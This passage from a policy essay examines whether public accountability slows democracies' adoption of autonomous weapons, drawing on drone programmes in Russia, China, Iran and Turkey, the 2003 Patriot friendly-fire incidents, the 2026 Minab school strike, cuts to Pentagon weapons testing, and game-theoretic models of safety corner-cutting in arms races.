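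The V2U is probably the best evidence in any current war that public accountability handicaps democracies in adopting autonomous weapons. Ukraine keeps a pilot in charge of most attack drones partly because cheap cameras cannot reliably distinguish soldiers from civilians. Russia seems to have accepted that risk and kept developing the V2U after it had killed civilians. This matches the worked example, in which only the leader who faces few consequences for accidents adopts a swarm that hunts deep in enemy territory.

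The difference between Russia and Ukraine may owe as much to whose towns the drones fly over as to whether leaders face voters. Russia uses the V2U in another country, and elected governments have also tolerated heavy harm to foreign civilians, as Israel did in Gaza. It is also unclear how many V2Us Russia has used or whether they have helped it much. A drone that attacks a crowd instead of carrying out its mission has failed militarily, even though it has killed people. So far, the V2U shows that Russia can field an autonomous weapon, but not that its ordinary units can use one routinely and well.

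### China's factories and its purges

China has the strongest industrial base of any country competing to adopt autonomous weapons. It dominates the world drone market and has a large self-driving vehicle business, and the People's Liberation Army (PLA) can draw on both. In September 2025 the PLA gave "unmanned intelligent forces" a prominent place in a parade in Beijing. The parade alone proves little, but procurement records also suggest progress. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, cites Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul, who analysed thousands of PLA purchase requests. They found prototypes for targeting, cyber operations, tracking submarines and helping commanders decide, and judged the programme to be further along than most observers assume. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* describes the PLA's interest in sensing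 at sea and in space. However, purchase requests are better evidence of what the PLA wants than of what its units can use.

Meanwhile Xi Jinping has removed most of the people who would command these systems. On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, and Liu Zhenli, who oversaw operational planning. Five of the six officers Xi appointed to the commission in 2022 are no longer on it. The sixth spent his career in party discipline and has never commanded troops in the field. Lim cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the military's key posts have permanent holders.

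The purges have also reached the people who buy and build weapons. Li Shangfu, who had run the army's equipment department before he became defence minister, lost his post in 2023, and the Communist Party expelled him for bribery the next year. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute found that arms revenues at the eight large Chinese firms it tracks fell by 10% in 2024, and by 31% at Norinco, the main maker of land weapons. The institute attributed the decline to corruption allegations that led officials to postpone or cancel major contracts.

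People who admire Beijing's power to "dictate top down" tend to leave out this sort of delay. A lack of accountability plausibly caused some of it, because bribery is easier where no journalist or opposition politician can look into a contract. Democracies have procurement scandals too, but they rarely lose most of their high command to them. The delay could still be temporary. Firms can recover cancelled orders within a few years, and if the purges do reduce bribery, China may later get better weapons for its money. The AI prototypes in the procurement records also suggest that turmoil among senior leaders has not stopped work at lower levels.

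### What Chinese officers complain about

Some of the best evidence about the PLA's problems comes from its own researchers. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* reviews 59 Chinese-language articles from 2020 to 2022. Many of the writers feared that China was behind the United States in fielding military AI. Bresnick, the study's author, told the Lawfare podcast that Chinese experts worry the gap may be widening, while Americans worry China is catching up.

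A more recent study, *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), reviewed more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025. Chinese researchers still complained that they had too little real-world data, especially about underwater and air combat. They proposed collecting more, simulating what they could not collect, and designing software that learns from fewer examples. They also worried that AI would make mistakes so unlike human ones that its users would miss them.

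The article writers also complained about the officers who would use AI. The PLA has long said that many of its officers have "five incapables": they cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make their own decisions, deploy forces or cope with surprises. Such officers might accept whatever the software recommends. The writers wanted more training in AI, and some proposed lending officers to civilian construction projects that use it.

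China's lack of combat experience explains most of its military's data problems, whatever its political system. China last fought a major war in 1979, and *How China's PLA Could Use Tech Like ChatGPT*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, ties the army's data problems to its lack of fighting. A democratic China that had stayed at peace since 1979 would also lack combat data. American officers have described their own service's data as being in poor shape, even after two decades of war. Officers' complaints about data can also be requests for money, and the Chinese complaints show that officers there can report technical problems in print. The RAND study by Wang and colleagues relied on journals and newspapers that may not reflect what ordinary units do.

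Political problems are harder to report. Lim searched more than 145,000 articles from PLA Daily, the army's official newspaper. References to fabricated data rose from six in all of 2025 to 24 in the first half of 2026, and new disciplinary rules warned officers against faking training results. More than a hundred articles discussed AI and data quality together, but none suggested that frightened officers might file false reports that would then be used to train military AI. Perhaps nobody has made the connection, or perhaps it is too dangerous to publish because it would mean blaming Xi's purges.

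False reporting would affect decision-support systems more than autonomous weapons. Software that advises a general on which brigades are ready for battle depends on what the brigades report, whereas a weapon that recognises ships learns mostly from cameras, radar and sonar. Lim makes a similar distinction. China may therefore find it easier to build machines that hit targets than software that helps inexperienced commanders choose them. False reports could still do harm later in a weapon's development, if officers hid a failed test and the army bought the weapon.

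### Iran and Turkey

Iran's drones are the simplest evidence that unaccountable governments can innovate. Iran developed the Shahed despite being much poorer than its main rivals and under sanctions for decades. The Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, first used it against Saudi Arabia in 2019. CSIS notes that Russia, China and the United States have all since made copies. The Revolutionary Guards, whose job includes protecting the regime, have run much of the drone programme, which fits the expectation that an autocrat will give new weapons to a force he trusts.

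Sanctions probably shaped the Shahed more than politics did, because a country that cannot buy modern aircraft has good reason to build cheap ones from civilian parts. The same kind of pressure hurt Kronshtadt's expensive drones, but in Iran it helped produce one of the most imitated weapons of the decade. Still, Iran has shown only that a weakly accountable state can invent and mass-produce a cheap weapon, not that it can master autonomy.

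Turkey is a harder case because its government is difficult to classify. In V-Dem, a dataset based on the judgments of country experts, Turkey has been classified since 2013 as an electoral autocracy, meaning that it holds multiparty elections that fall short of being free and fair. The Polity scale runs from −10 to 10, and researchers usually call a country a democracy if it scores at least 6. Turkey scored comfortably above 6 in the 2000s but had fallen to −4 by 2018, which makes it a mixed regime.

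Turkey's drone industry developed as its democracy weakened. Baykar, a family firm, was already making small military drones in the 2000s. Its best-known product, the Bayraktar TB2, is a remotely piloted aircraft that first fired a missile in a test in December 2015. A study that counts only the year Turkey acquired armed drones would therefore credit a non-democracy, even though much of the groundwork was laid earlier, when Turkey was more democratic. Turkey is also an exception to the finding that mixed regimes are less likely than either democracies or autocracies to develop armed drones.

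Turkey had strong motives that had little to do with regime type. It was fighting Kurdish insurgents, and the United States would not sell it armed drones. Political connections may also have helped Baykar, which makes the TB2 drone, since its chief engineer married President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's daughter in 2016. But foreign customers without such ties have bought the TB2 in large numbers, so favouritism cannot explain its success. Erdoğan also still needed votes, and he made drones a theme of his 2023 election campaign. Having to win elections gives a government a reason to buy more of a weapon that voters are proud of.

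Turkey may also have been early with autonomous weapons. In 2021 UN investigators reported that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, in a mode that needed no connection to an operator. The manufacturer replied that the drone could not attack until a person pressed a button, and the investigators did not establish that it had killed anyone. As with the V2U, it is easier to show that the drone had no link to an operator than to show that it selected its own target.

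### Brakes that only autocracies have

If a democracy has had a failure similar to one of these, a lack of accountability was not necessary to produce it. The judgments in the last column of the table are based on this comparison and on other possible explanations.

| Failure | Another explanation | Closest democratic parallel | Role of missing accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia adopted the Uran-9 after poor trials | Immature technology | The US Army's Shadow drone | Small |
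| Kronshtadt did not deliver its swarm | Sanctions | The Pentagon's Replicator shortfall | Small |
| A commander sent critical drone pilots into an assault | Shortage of infantry | No close parallel | Large |
| The PLA lacks combat data and skilled users | No major war since 1979 | Poorly organised US Army data | Small |
| Purges emptied China's high command and held up contracts | Real corruption | Smaller-scale dismissals of US generals since 2025 | Large |

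The failures in which accountability matters most all involve rulers or commanders who fear or punish their own people. Such leaders can remove the best people and silence the rest, which a rule or a budget dispute does not do. Their fear has less effect on purely technical work. Engineers in Russian garages and Chinese laboratories seem to have had considerable freedom, as long as they did not become a political threat.

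A ruler might also fear losing political control over the machines, but so far there is little sign that this fear has slowed any country's weapons programmes. Wang and colleagues found no Chinese military articles about making AI "politically reliable", although the government has strict rules on what civilian AI may say about the army. They suggest that the PLA may simply take its software's reliability for granted. Russia monitors the people working with military AI more closely than the AI itself. A draft law of March 2026 would involve the security services in certifying civilian AI but exempt defence. The head of the FSB, the domestic security service, sits on Putin's new AI commission, and one of Rubikon's deputy commanders deals with political affairs and counterintelligence.

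One policy could slow Russia's adoption of autonomous weapons. In November 2025 Putin said that defence and other critical fields must rely only on AI developed in Russia. Russian developers mostly adapt American, European and Chinese models, and the country has little computing power for training its own. If officials enforced the rule strictly, Russian forces would have to give up better software to keep control. But democracies also restrict foreign technology, as American limits on Chinese drone parts show, so even this obstacle is not unique to autocracies.

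Chinese military writing is equally cautious about handing decisions to machines. PLA Daily published 153 articles in 2025 stating that a human commander must keep the final decision and responsibility, up from 45 in 2018. Lim stresses this growth, but the newspaper's coverage of AI grew nearly as fast, so these articles rose only from about 5% to 6% of that coverage. The newspaper mostly justifies the principle on professional grounds, arguing that only a person can bear responsibility for war, and mentions Party control far less often. Nothing obliges Xi to follow the principle, and he may want AI because he distrusts his commanders. Still, the Chinese army's official position is close to what American generals say about their own weapons, and voters didn't force either military to adopt it.

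## Does outside scrutiny make fielded systems work better?

The third premise of the handicap claim, that public objections delay weapons without improving them, is only partly right. Testers and investigators have repeatedly found serious faults in highly automated systems, but armed forces have often left those faults in place. Nobody has measured whether weapons that face more outside scrutiny fail less often.

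### How scrutiny could speed adoption

Scrutiny takes time, but it can speed up useful adoption if it makes soldiers more willing to use a weapon. Independent testers have less reason than a programme's managers to overlook a fault, and reporters and legislators can embarrass an army that ignores one. The American warship captain who delayed an AI update off Yemen already had the software but didn't trust it. Steckler expects trust to determine how widely the military uses AI, and warns that severely cutting the Pentagon's testing capacity could discourage adoption. An article in War on the Rocks suggests that the trust of the troops who operate a system is arguably the only kind that matters.

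A rough calculation shows when the delay is worth it. Suppose an army will need a weapon for T years, testing delays it by d years, and testing raises the share of units that use it from u to v. Testing increases total use if

v·(T − d) > u·T

If the weapon is useful for five years, testing takes one, and 40% of units would use the untested version, then testing is worth the delay once it raises that share above 50%. In a war that lasts only a year, testing can't be worth the delay, because the weapon arrives when the fighting is over. The formula leaves out two factors. The deaths a faulty weapon would cause favour testing, while the faults troops would find by using it favour fielding it early.

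### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The US Army's Patriot battery shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the battery fires unless the operator stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon system, and one of the few with a well-documented combat record. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), a psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in much more cluttered skies, and the Army's first guidance was not to use the automatic mode at all. That changed after crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

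Early on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The battery had mistaken the aircraft for a missile that homes in on radar, and the crew had less than ten seconds to decide. The Register (2004) reported that the electronic system that should have identified the aircraft as friendly had failed.

Commanders responded by putting launchers on standby so that someone could check again before anything fired. But the batteries stayed in automatic mode. When radar interference later produced a false missile track, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only that they should prepare to fire. A battery fired at once, and its interceptor destroyed a US Navy F/A-18. The two shootings killed three airmen.

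American Patriots fired at 11 targets in that war, and two of them (18%) were friendly aircraft. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each Iraqi missile that Patriot engaged, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defense secretary. That is about one mistake per 20,000 sorties. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, a system can be right almost every time and still fire a worrying share of its shots at its own side. Errors this rare are also hard to find in tests. At that rate, a trial with 500 friendly flights would have had only about a 2% chance of producing one.

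Testers found the problem anyway, perhaps because they tried harder cases than an average flight. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of two decades of work on Patriot's human operators, reports that a series of operational tests had shown the software misclassifying targets. Upgrades did not fully fix this, and the warnings never reached operators' training. The contractor, the Army's developers and its testers all overlooked or played down the human problems, usually by calling them training issues that someone could fix later. Crews learned to trust the system without question. Hawley had warned about over-reliance in an unpublished 1992 paper, and after the shootings a technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that in it he had predicted everything that happened.

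### What the investigations changed

The Army, the Air Force, the British defence ministry and the Defense Science Board all investigated friendly fire by Patriot. The Army's board of inquiry criticised training based on "rote drills" and concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews with so little preparation. The Army had already admitted, in a briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that officers had lost much of their skill at tracking friendly aircraft during 12 years of concentrating on missiles. The Senate Armed Services Committee complained that the military had been slow to meet longstanding needs for identifying friendly forces.

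The Defense Science Board blamed the identification system, which had also performed poorly in exercises, and the failure of different air defence systems to share what they detected. It also thought Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than a sky full of friendly aircraft, and recommended giving operators more control.

The Army added a layer of oversight to decisions to fire, rewrote software and began teaching crews to question the system's output. However, in a 2006 test of the new software, mistaken shootings and the conditions that lead to them were still much too common. The formal request to release the software mostly left out the human problems. In 2017, Hawley wrote that similar incidents still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script. Crews were not getting much more training, and they still moved on to other jobs before they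 became proficient.

The Patriot case shows that an army can lose the use of a weapon by fielding it before fixing it, though it doesn't show that scrutiny reliably fixes weapons. After the second shooting, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence, although ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to ask. Patriot did not fire again during the invasion, and similar restrictions were still in force in 2017. If the Army had acted on its prewar tests, it might have kept more freedom to fire.

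### Too much trust and too little

Not knowing when a machine fails may lead people to trust it either too much or too little. Horowitz and Kahn studied this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants tried to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile and could change their answers after advice from a person or an AI. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Responses also depended on the difficulty of the task, participants' confidence in themselves and how competent they believed the adviser to be.

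The participants were members of the public doing an online task, not soldiers in combat. But the pattern suggests that a short course on a new system could be worse than it looks, because it might lead operators to trust the system before they know enough to doubt it. Patriot's crews were good at their drills but had never heard about the misclassified targets. Telling operators how a weapon failed its tests is one of the cheapest ways for an army to counter over-reliance, and outside testers make those failures harder to hide.

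### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. The strike killed at least about 120 children. Estimates of the total death toll range from about 150 to the 182 reported by Iranian state media. Just Security identifies the weapon as a Tomahawk cruise missile, which no other country in the war is known to operate.

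The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guards naval base and had once been inside the base's perimeter. A wall separating them appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to satellite analysis by Amnesty International cited by Air Force Times. The school had its own website.

American reporters have pieced together much of how the Minab school became a target. An intelligence analyst noted in 2019 that the site had changed, but the note never reached the people choosing targets, The Decoder reports, citing the Los Angeles Times. The military kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target, according to a letter to Hegseth published by the Office of Senator Kaine. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform displayed alerts to re-verify old intelligence and that people ignored them for "expediency" (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings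 before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*).

### What is not established about AI's part

The software in question is Maven, the decision-support system that Google's employees once protested against. American officials said the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons, according to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Reports differ over what the AI did at Minab:

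- Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed people and outdated data.
- Bloomberg reported in September that officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review blamed old imagery, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises that investigation under a headline that goes further than its findings.
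- Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, the retired general in that headline, was giving his opinion.
- The Decoder says that Claude, the language model inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest.

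No published evidence shows that AI caused the strike. It is still unclear whether the software picked out the school or passed along an entry already in a database, how closely anyone checked the result, and whether planners working without AI would have noticed the mistake. A person relying on the same outdated file could easily have approved the same target.

AI could still have contributed by producing targets faster than people could check them. If comparing old and new satellite images took an analyst an hour per target, checking 1,000 targets in a day would need 125 analysts working eight-hour shifts. In CNN's account, the software seems to have given a useful warning that people overrode, which complicates the idea that they relied on it too much. Both accounts could be true if planners trusted the target list and treated the warnings as a nuisance.

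Michigan Public (2026) reports that Hegseth, soon after taking office, drastically scaled back a Pentagon office that Congress had created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians. If Bloomberg's sources are right that staffing cuts contributed to the strike, that is direct evidence that such checks do more than cause delay. But nobody has shown that a fully staffed office would have caught this target among so many.

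### Does accountability still work after the fact?

By 5 March Reuters had already reported that an initial military inquiry found American forces probably responsible for the school strike (Stewart and Ali, in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). A week later, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target.

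The Pentagon has published no findings. An independent officer's report reached Central Command in April, and in May its commander told Congress that the full investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). An official gave CNN a plausible reason for the later delay, saying it was necessary because the failures went back years and involved several layers of the system, in a report that Egypt Independent republished. But in October Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials intended to hold the report until after the midterm elections, according to DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026). Five days later, Hegseth said that the investigation was still under way and that he would release it "when it's time" (Rupar (2026)). The Pentagon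 still had not released it by 26 November, more than three weeks after the vote, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

Congress has mostly written letters. Its most forceful step was a provision in the Senate's draft defence bill that would restrict three-quarters of Hegseth's travel budget until he hands over details of the strike (Bloomberg Government, *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls' School Strike*, June 2026). Even if the provision becomes law, it will come too late for anyone who wanted the official findings before voting.

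Nine months is not long compared with the Patriot investigations. The British published their findings after about 14 months, and the Defense Science Board published a summary after nearly two years, with the full version still classified. But the Patriot victims were American and British aircrew, and both governments had strong reasons to prevent a third shootdown. The children killed in Minab had no allied government to press their case. This fits the expectation that foreign deaths do leaders less political damage, though two cases can't establish that.

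### The cuts to the testing office

Congress set up the Pentagon's office for operational testing in 1983, after scandals including M16 rifles jamming in Vietnam and test failures of an anti-aircraft gun called the Sergeant York. CBS News reports that, by law, no weapon system can enter full production without the office's approval. The office is part of the Pentagon but reports to Congress as well as to the defense secretary, so it is one of the main ways outsiders can learn whether a weapon works.

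In May 2025, Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, and ended its contractor support. He wrote that the office performed "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that hurt the department's ability to field the best systems quickly, according to Military Times (2025). He expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year from its budget of roughly $377 million.

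Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined the results a year later. The table shows authorised civilian posts, as reported in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The first row totals the office's units.

| Civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole office | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
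| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Other counts of the civilian staff before the cuts range from 82 to 126, probably because some include vacant posts or use different dates. The office also reduced the number of weapons programmes it oversees, from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, although GAO found that several factors contributed to the reduction. Before the cuts, the office had about three programmes for each civilian post. Afterwards it had nearly six, even with a third fewer programmes, and by January it had just under four.

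GAO found that the cuts streamlined some processes but left staff with more work than they could handle and with programmes outside their expertise. Staff told GAO that they lost access to a central store of test data for about two months. In a letter to Hegseth that the Office of Senator Warren (2026) published in August, members of both armed services committees quote GAO's warning that troops could now receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". They also complain that all of the testing office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July.

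These measured effects are only on oversight. GAO did not find that any weapon had failed because of the cuts, and a year is too short for most such failures to appear. There is also no public evidence that the cuts got weapons to troops faster. By May 2026 the Pentagon had given GAO no analysis to justify the cuts, according to the letter.

### When scrutiny adds nothing

Rules meant to ensure accountability can become a formality. For roughly 20 years, American air defences had to operate under "positive human control", a term nobody clearly defined. Hawley says the rule had little effect on how the Army built or used these systems, and that officials could claim to meet it by having "a warm body at the system's control station". A poorly trained operator would satisfy such a rule without making the weapon safer.

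Testing can also come too late to help much. Hawley complains that the Pentagon leaves most serious evaluation until a system is nearly finished, when there is rarely time or money to redesign it. America's civil aviation regulator spent more than $3.5 billion on an automated air traffic control system before abandoning it in the 1990s, after controllers resisted it and tests cast doubt on its reliability. The regulator was probably right to stop, but earlier tests with working controllers might have saved much of the money.

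The threat of exposure gives officials a reason to hide problems or avoid looking for them. GAO raised the concern that the armed services may be using fast-track programmes to avoid operational testing. In February 2026, only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on one such route were on the testing office's list. The Pentagon's reported plan to withhold the Minab findings until after an election is a similar problem, since a government that didn't fear voters would have had no reason to wait for the election.

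Scrutiny can also make people too cautious or punish the wrong people. Some restrictions on Patriot may have lasted longer than the risk justified. After the F/A-18 shooting, the Army's board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready status. Hawley considered this unfair because the crew had done what the Army trained it to do. War on the Rocks warns that if engineers define trustworthiness as technical assurance, the military could spend huge sums on systems it can never fully field.

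These are good reasons to change how the Pentagon tests weapons, but weak reasons to test them less. Steckler wants the department to keep testing and oversight but modernise them, with more test environments, more teams that deliberately try to make systems fail, clear minimum requirements and meaningful human authority over the use of force. GAO recommended in December 2025 that testers join programmes early and test in quick cycles, partly because this would deliver weapons sooner. By August 2026, according to the lawmakers' letter, the Pentagon had acted on none of GAO's 13 recommendations.

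The roughly 90 programmes dropped from the testing office's list could eventually provide better evidence on the third premise. If they fail more often than similar programmes that stayed on the list, the office's oversight was making systems more reliable, though it delayed them. If they reach the troops sooner and work just as well, Hegseth was right. Officials may have dropped the simplest programmes first, which would make the cuts look less harmful than they were. Outsiders will also struggle to compare the two groups unless the Pentagon resumes publishing its test reports.

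## What does belief in a handicap do to an arms race?

If a government believes that caution is making it lose an arms race, it has a reason to be less cautious, even if that belief is wrong. Its rival may then notice the change and speed up too. So the claim that accountability handicaps democracies, whether or not it is true, can affect which weapons countries build and how carefully they test them.

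### The security dilemma

In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis described a "security dilemma", in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Charles Glaser later pointed out that it isn't obvious why the first state should mind, since a less secure rival may be easier to deter. It should mind if the rival responds, because both may then spend more and end up no safer. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, adds that both can end up worse off if the new weapon makes war worse. Germany developed chemical weapons in the First World War partly because it feared French work on poison gas, and soldiers on both sides suffered without either side gaining much.

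Autonomy could follow the same pattern. In 2016 Robert Work asked how the United States would respond "if our competitors go to Terminators" that make decisions faster than people do, even if the decisions are bad. If it responded by automating more, its rivals would have a reason to do the same, and commanders on both sides might lose the ability to stop a fight. Scharre compares this to stock markets, where trading at superhuman speed has contributed to sudden crashes. War has no equivalent of the regulators who can halt trading during a crash.

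Belief in the handicap claim makes the dilemma harder to escape. A government that expects an authoritarian rival to press ahead regardless will see little point in holding back to reassure it.

### Is it an arms race?

Scharre, who works at the think tank that hosted Work's 2015 speech, thinks "arms race" is the wrong term for military AI. Like Horowitz, he compares AI to electricity rather than to a missile, and he says spending on it is too low to count as an arms race. He uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, in which comparable rivals increase their military spending abnormally fast because of each other. Wallace considered growth of 4% to 5% a year after inflation normal, and growth above 10% a sign of a race. By one estimate, the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. In a later interview with Rodriguez, Scharre put AI's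 share at roughly 1% and called the contest with China an "adoption competition", which depends on whose organisations can make use of the technology.

But Wallace's test could easily miss a race in one cheap technology. If AI is 1% of the budget, doubling it raises total spending by only 1%. The 2020 figure may also be badly out of date, since senators were expecting money for autonomous weapons to rise steeply by May 2026.

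Scharre argued in a 2019 article excerpted by CNAS (2019) that the real danger for each country is that the perception of a race will lead everyone to deploy unsafe systems, not that the country will fall behind. TIME reports that he also worries a lack of coordination could lead to a dangerous arms race.

### A model of cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how a race can make everyone less careful. The model describes teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, so it needs some adapting before it applies to weapons.

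Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them.

Suppose there are two teams, and both know that one leads by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can win only with safety just below s − Δ, so winning is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)·s. It will let the leader win if

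(1 − e)·s ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ/e

The leader therefore chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the level of enmity (Δ/e), up to a maximum of 1. With enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, its safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. If the teams are level, both cut safety to zero. Greater enmity always increases the danger, and extra teams usually do. More information can also increase the danger, because teams that learn they are close have more reason to cut corners.

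### What if the public sets a minimum?

A small extension of the model shows what happens when one state's public insists on a minimum level of safety. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose a democracy cannot go below a safety level of 0.6, its rival has no minimum, and enmity is 0.5. The last two columns show the outcome's expected value to the democracy.

| Democracy's position | Without the minimum | With the minimum | Value without | Value with |
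|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead by 0.4 | Democracy wins with safety 0.8 | Democracy wins with safety 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Ahead by 0.25 | Democracy wins with safety 0.5 | Rival wins with safety 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Level | Either wins with safety 0 | Rival wins with safety 0.6 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Behind by 0.2 | Rival wins with safety 0.4 | Rival wins with safety 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The second row best supports the handicap claim. The rival can win by lowering its safety to just under 0.35, and winning this way is worth more to it than the 0.30 it would get by letting the democracy win. Because of the minimum, the democracy loses the race and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 65%. In this example, the democracy is worse off with the minimum whenever its lead is between 0.12 and 0.3.

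When the democracy is level or behind, the rival can win without cutting its own safety as far, because it knows the minimum keeps the democracy from going below 0.6. A democracy that is behind loses either way, but it would rather lose to a careful rival than a reckless one. That benefit disappears if enmity is 1, meaning a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

The democracy is still tempted to remove the minimum. In each of the last three rows, it could win by secretly lowering its safety to just under 0.6, which would be worth almost 0.6 to it. But if the rival found out, it would cut its own safety too, and both would get the outcomes in the "without" columns. Those would be good for a democracy with a lead of 0.25 but terrible for one that was level with its rival.

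A false belief can do damage even when the minimum wouldn't stop the democracy from winning. Suppose the democracy is ahead by 0.4 but thinks its lead is only 0.25. It removes the minimum and chooses safety of 0.5. It wins, as it would have with the minimum in place, but the chance of disaster has risen from 20% to 50%. A government could make this mistake if it noticed that its rival has no voters to answer to but overlooked how purges, corruption and false reporting reduce the rival's capability.

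### From AI projects to weapons

The race to field autonomous weapons has no single end point, and countries can copy one another. An accident with one of these weapons is more likely to kill nearby troops or civilians than to harm both rival countries equally. Safety can also add to a weapon's military value, since a shot that hits the wrong target is wasted.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) adapt the model to dangerous military technologies in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They add luck, so a higher score improves a state's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee a win. States then usually cut fewer corners, because cutting corners is less likely to change the result. Emery-Xu and colleagues would also expect little corner-cutting in a race to build a new fighter jet, even between bitter rivals, because the loser doesn't lose much.

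Most autonomous weapons probably resemble the fighter more than the first atomic bomb. But leaders act on what they think is at stake. In 2017 Vladimir Putin said that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world". Anyone who believes that should treat enmity as close to 1. In the original model, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 halves the safety of a side that is 0.2 ahead, from 0.4 to 0.2.

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' account, a democracy minds disasters more than an autocracy does, but it chooses less safety against an autocracy than against another democracy. Their work therefore does not show that democracies are simply safer. The assumption that democracies mind disasters more is plausible for disasters that kill their own people, but weaker for harm to foreigners, which democracies have often tolerated.

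*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a paper by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, finds in a model that a state far behind will wait rather than use a risky technology. A state is dangerous when it is close enough to win by cutting corners and strongly wants to avoid losing.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some evidence about how people behave in such races. Participants played in pairs, choosing repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps but increased their own risk of a setback. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often people chose the unsafe option. They were significantly more likely to choose it if their opponent had done so in the previous round, with odds about 1.8 to 1.9 times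 as high in the fullest models. Participants who were behind also tended to take more risks, though the statistical support for that was weaker.

These last two results came from exploratory analysis after the main hypotheses had failed, and the participants were not military leaders. But the results suggest that telling officials a rival is cutting corners could encourage them to do the same, regardless of how dangerous the technology is.

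The models also assume that giving up safety makes development faster. At the Pentagon it may save very little time, since the longest delays often come from immature technology and a lack of factories. The F-35 fighter went into production before its first test flight, yet took 25 years from conception to its first operational deployment. Frank Kendall, who later warned that rivals would not be as constrained as the United States, called the early start "acquisition malpractice". Scharre writes that the V-22 Osprey programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people.

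Armed forces can rush a programme even without a foreign rival. The V-22's manager, for example, blamed a funding deadline for the rush. Belief that accountability is a handicap adds to the pressure and encourages leaders to choose the wrong remedy. They cut testing, which a defence secretary can do with a memo, instead of building factories, which takes years.

### The bomber and missile gaps

The United States twice overestimated Soviet forces in the early Cold War. In the mid-1950s the Soviet Union seemed to be building a large force of long-range bombers. As intelligence disproved this, fear of missiles replaced fear of bombers, according to Bird and Bird in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA history. The Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched the Sputnik satellite that October. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted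 that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages".

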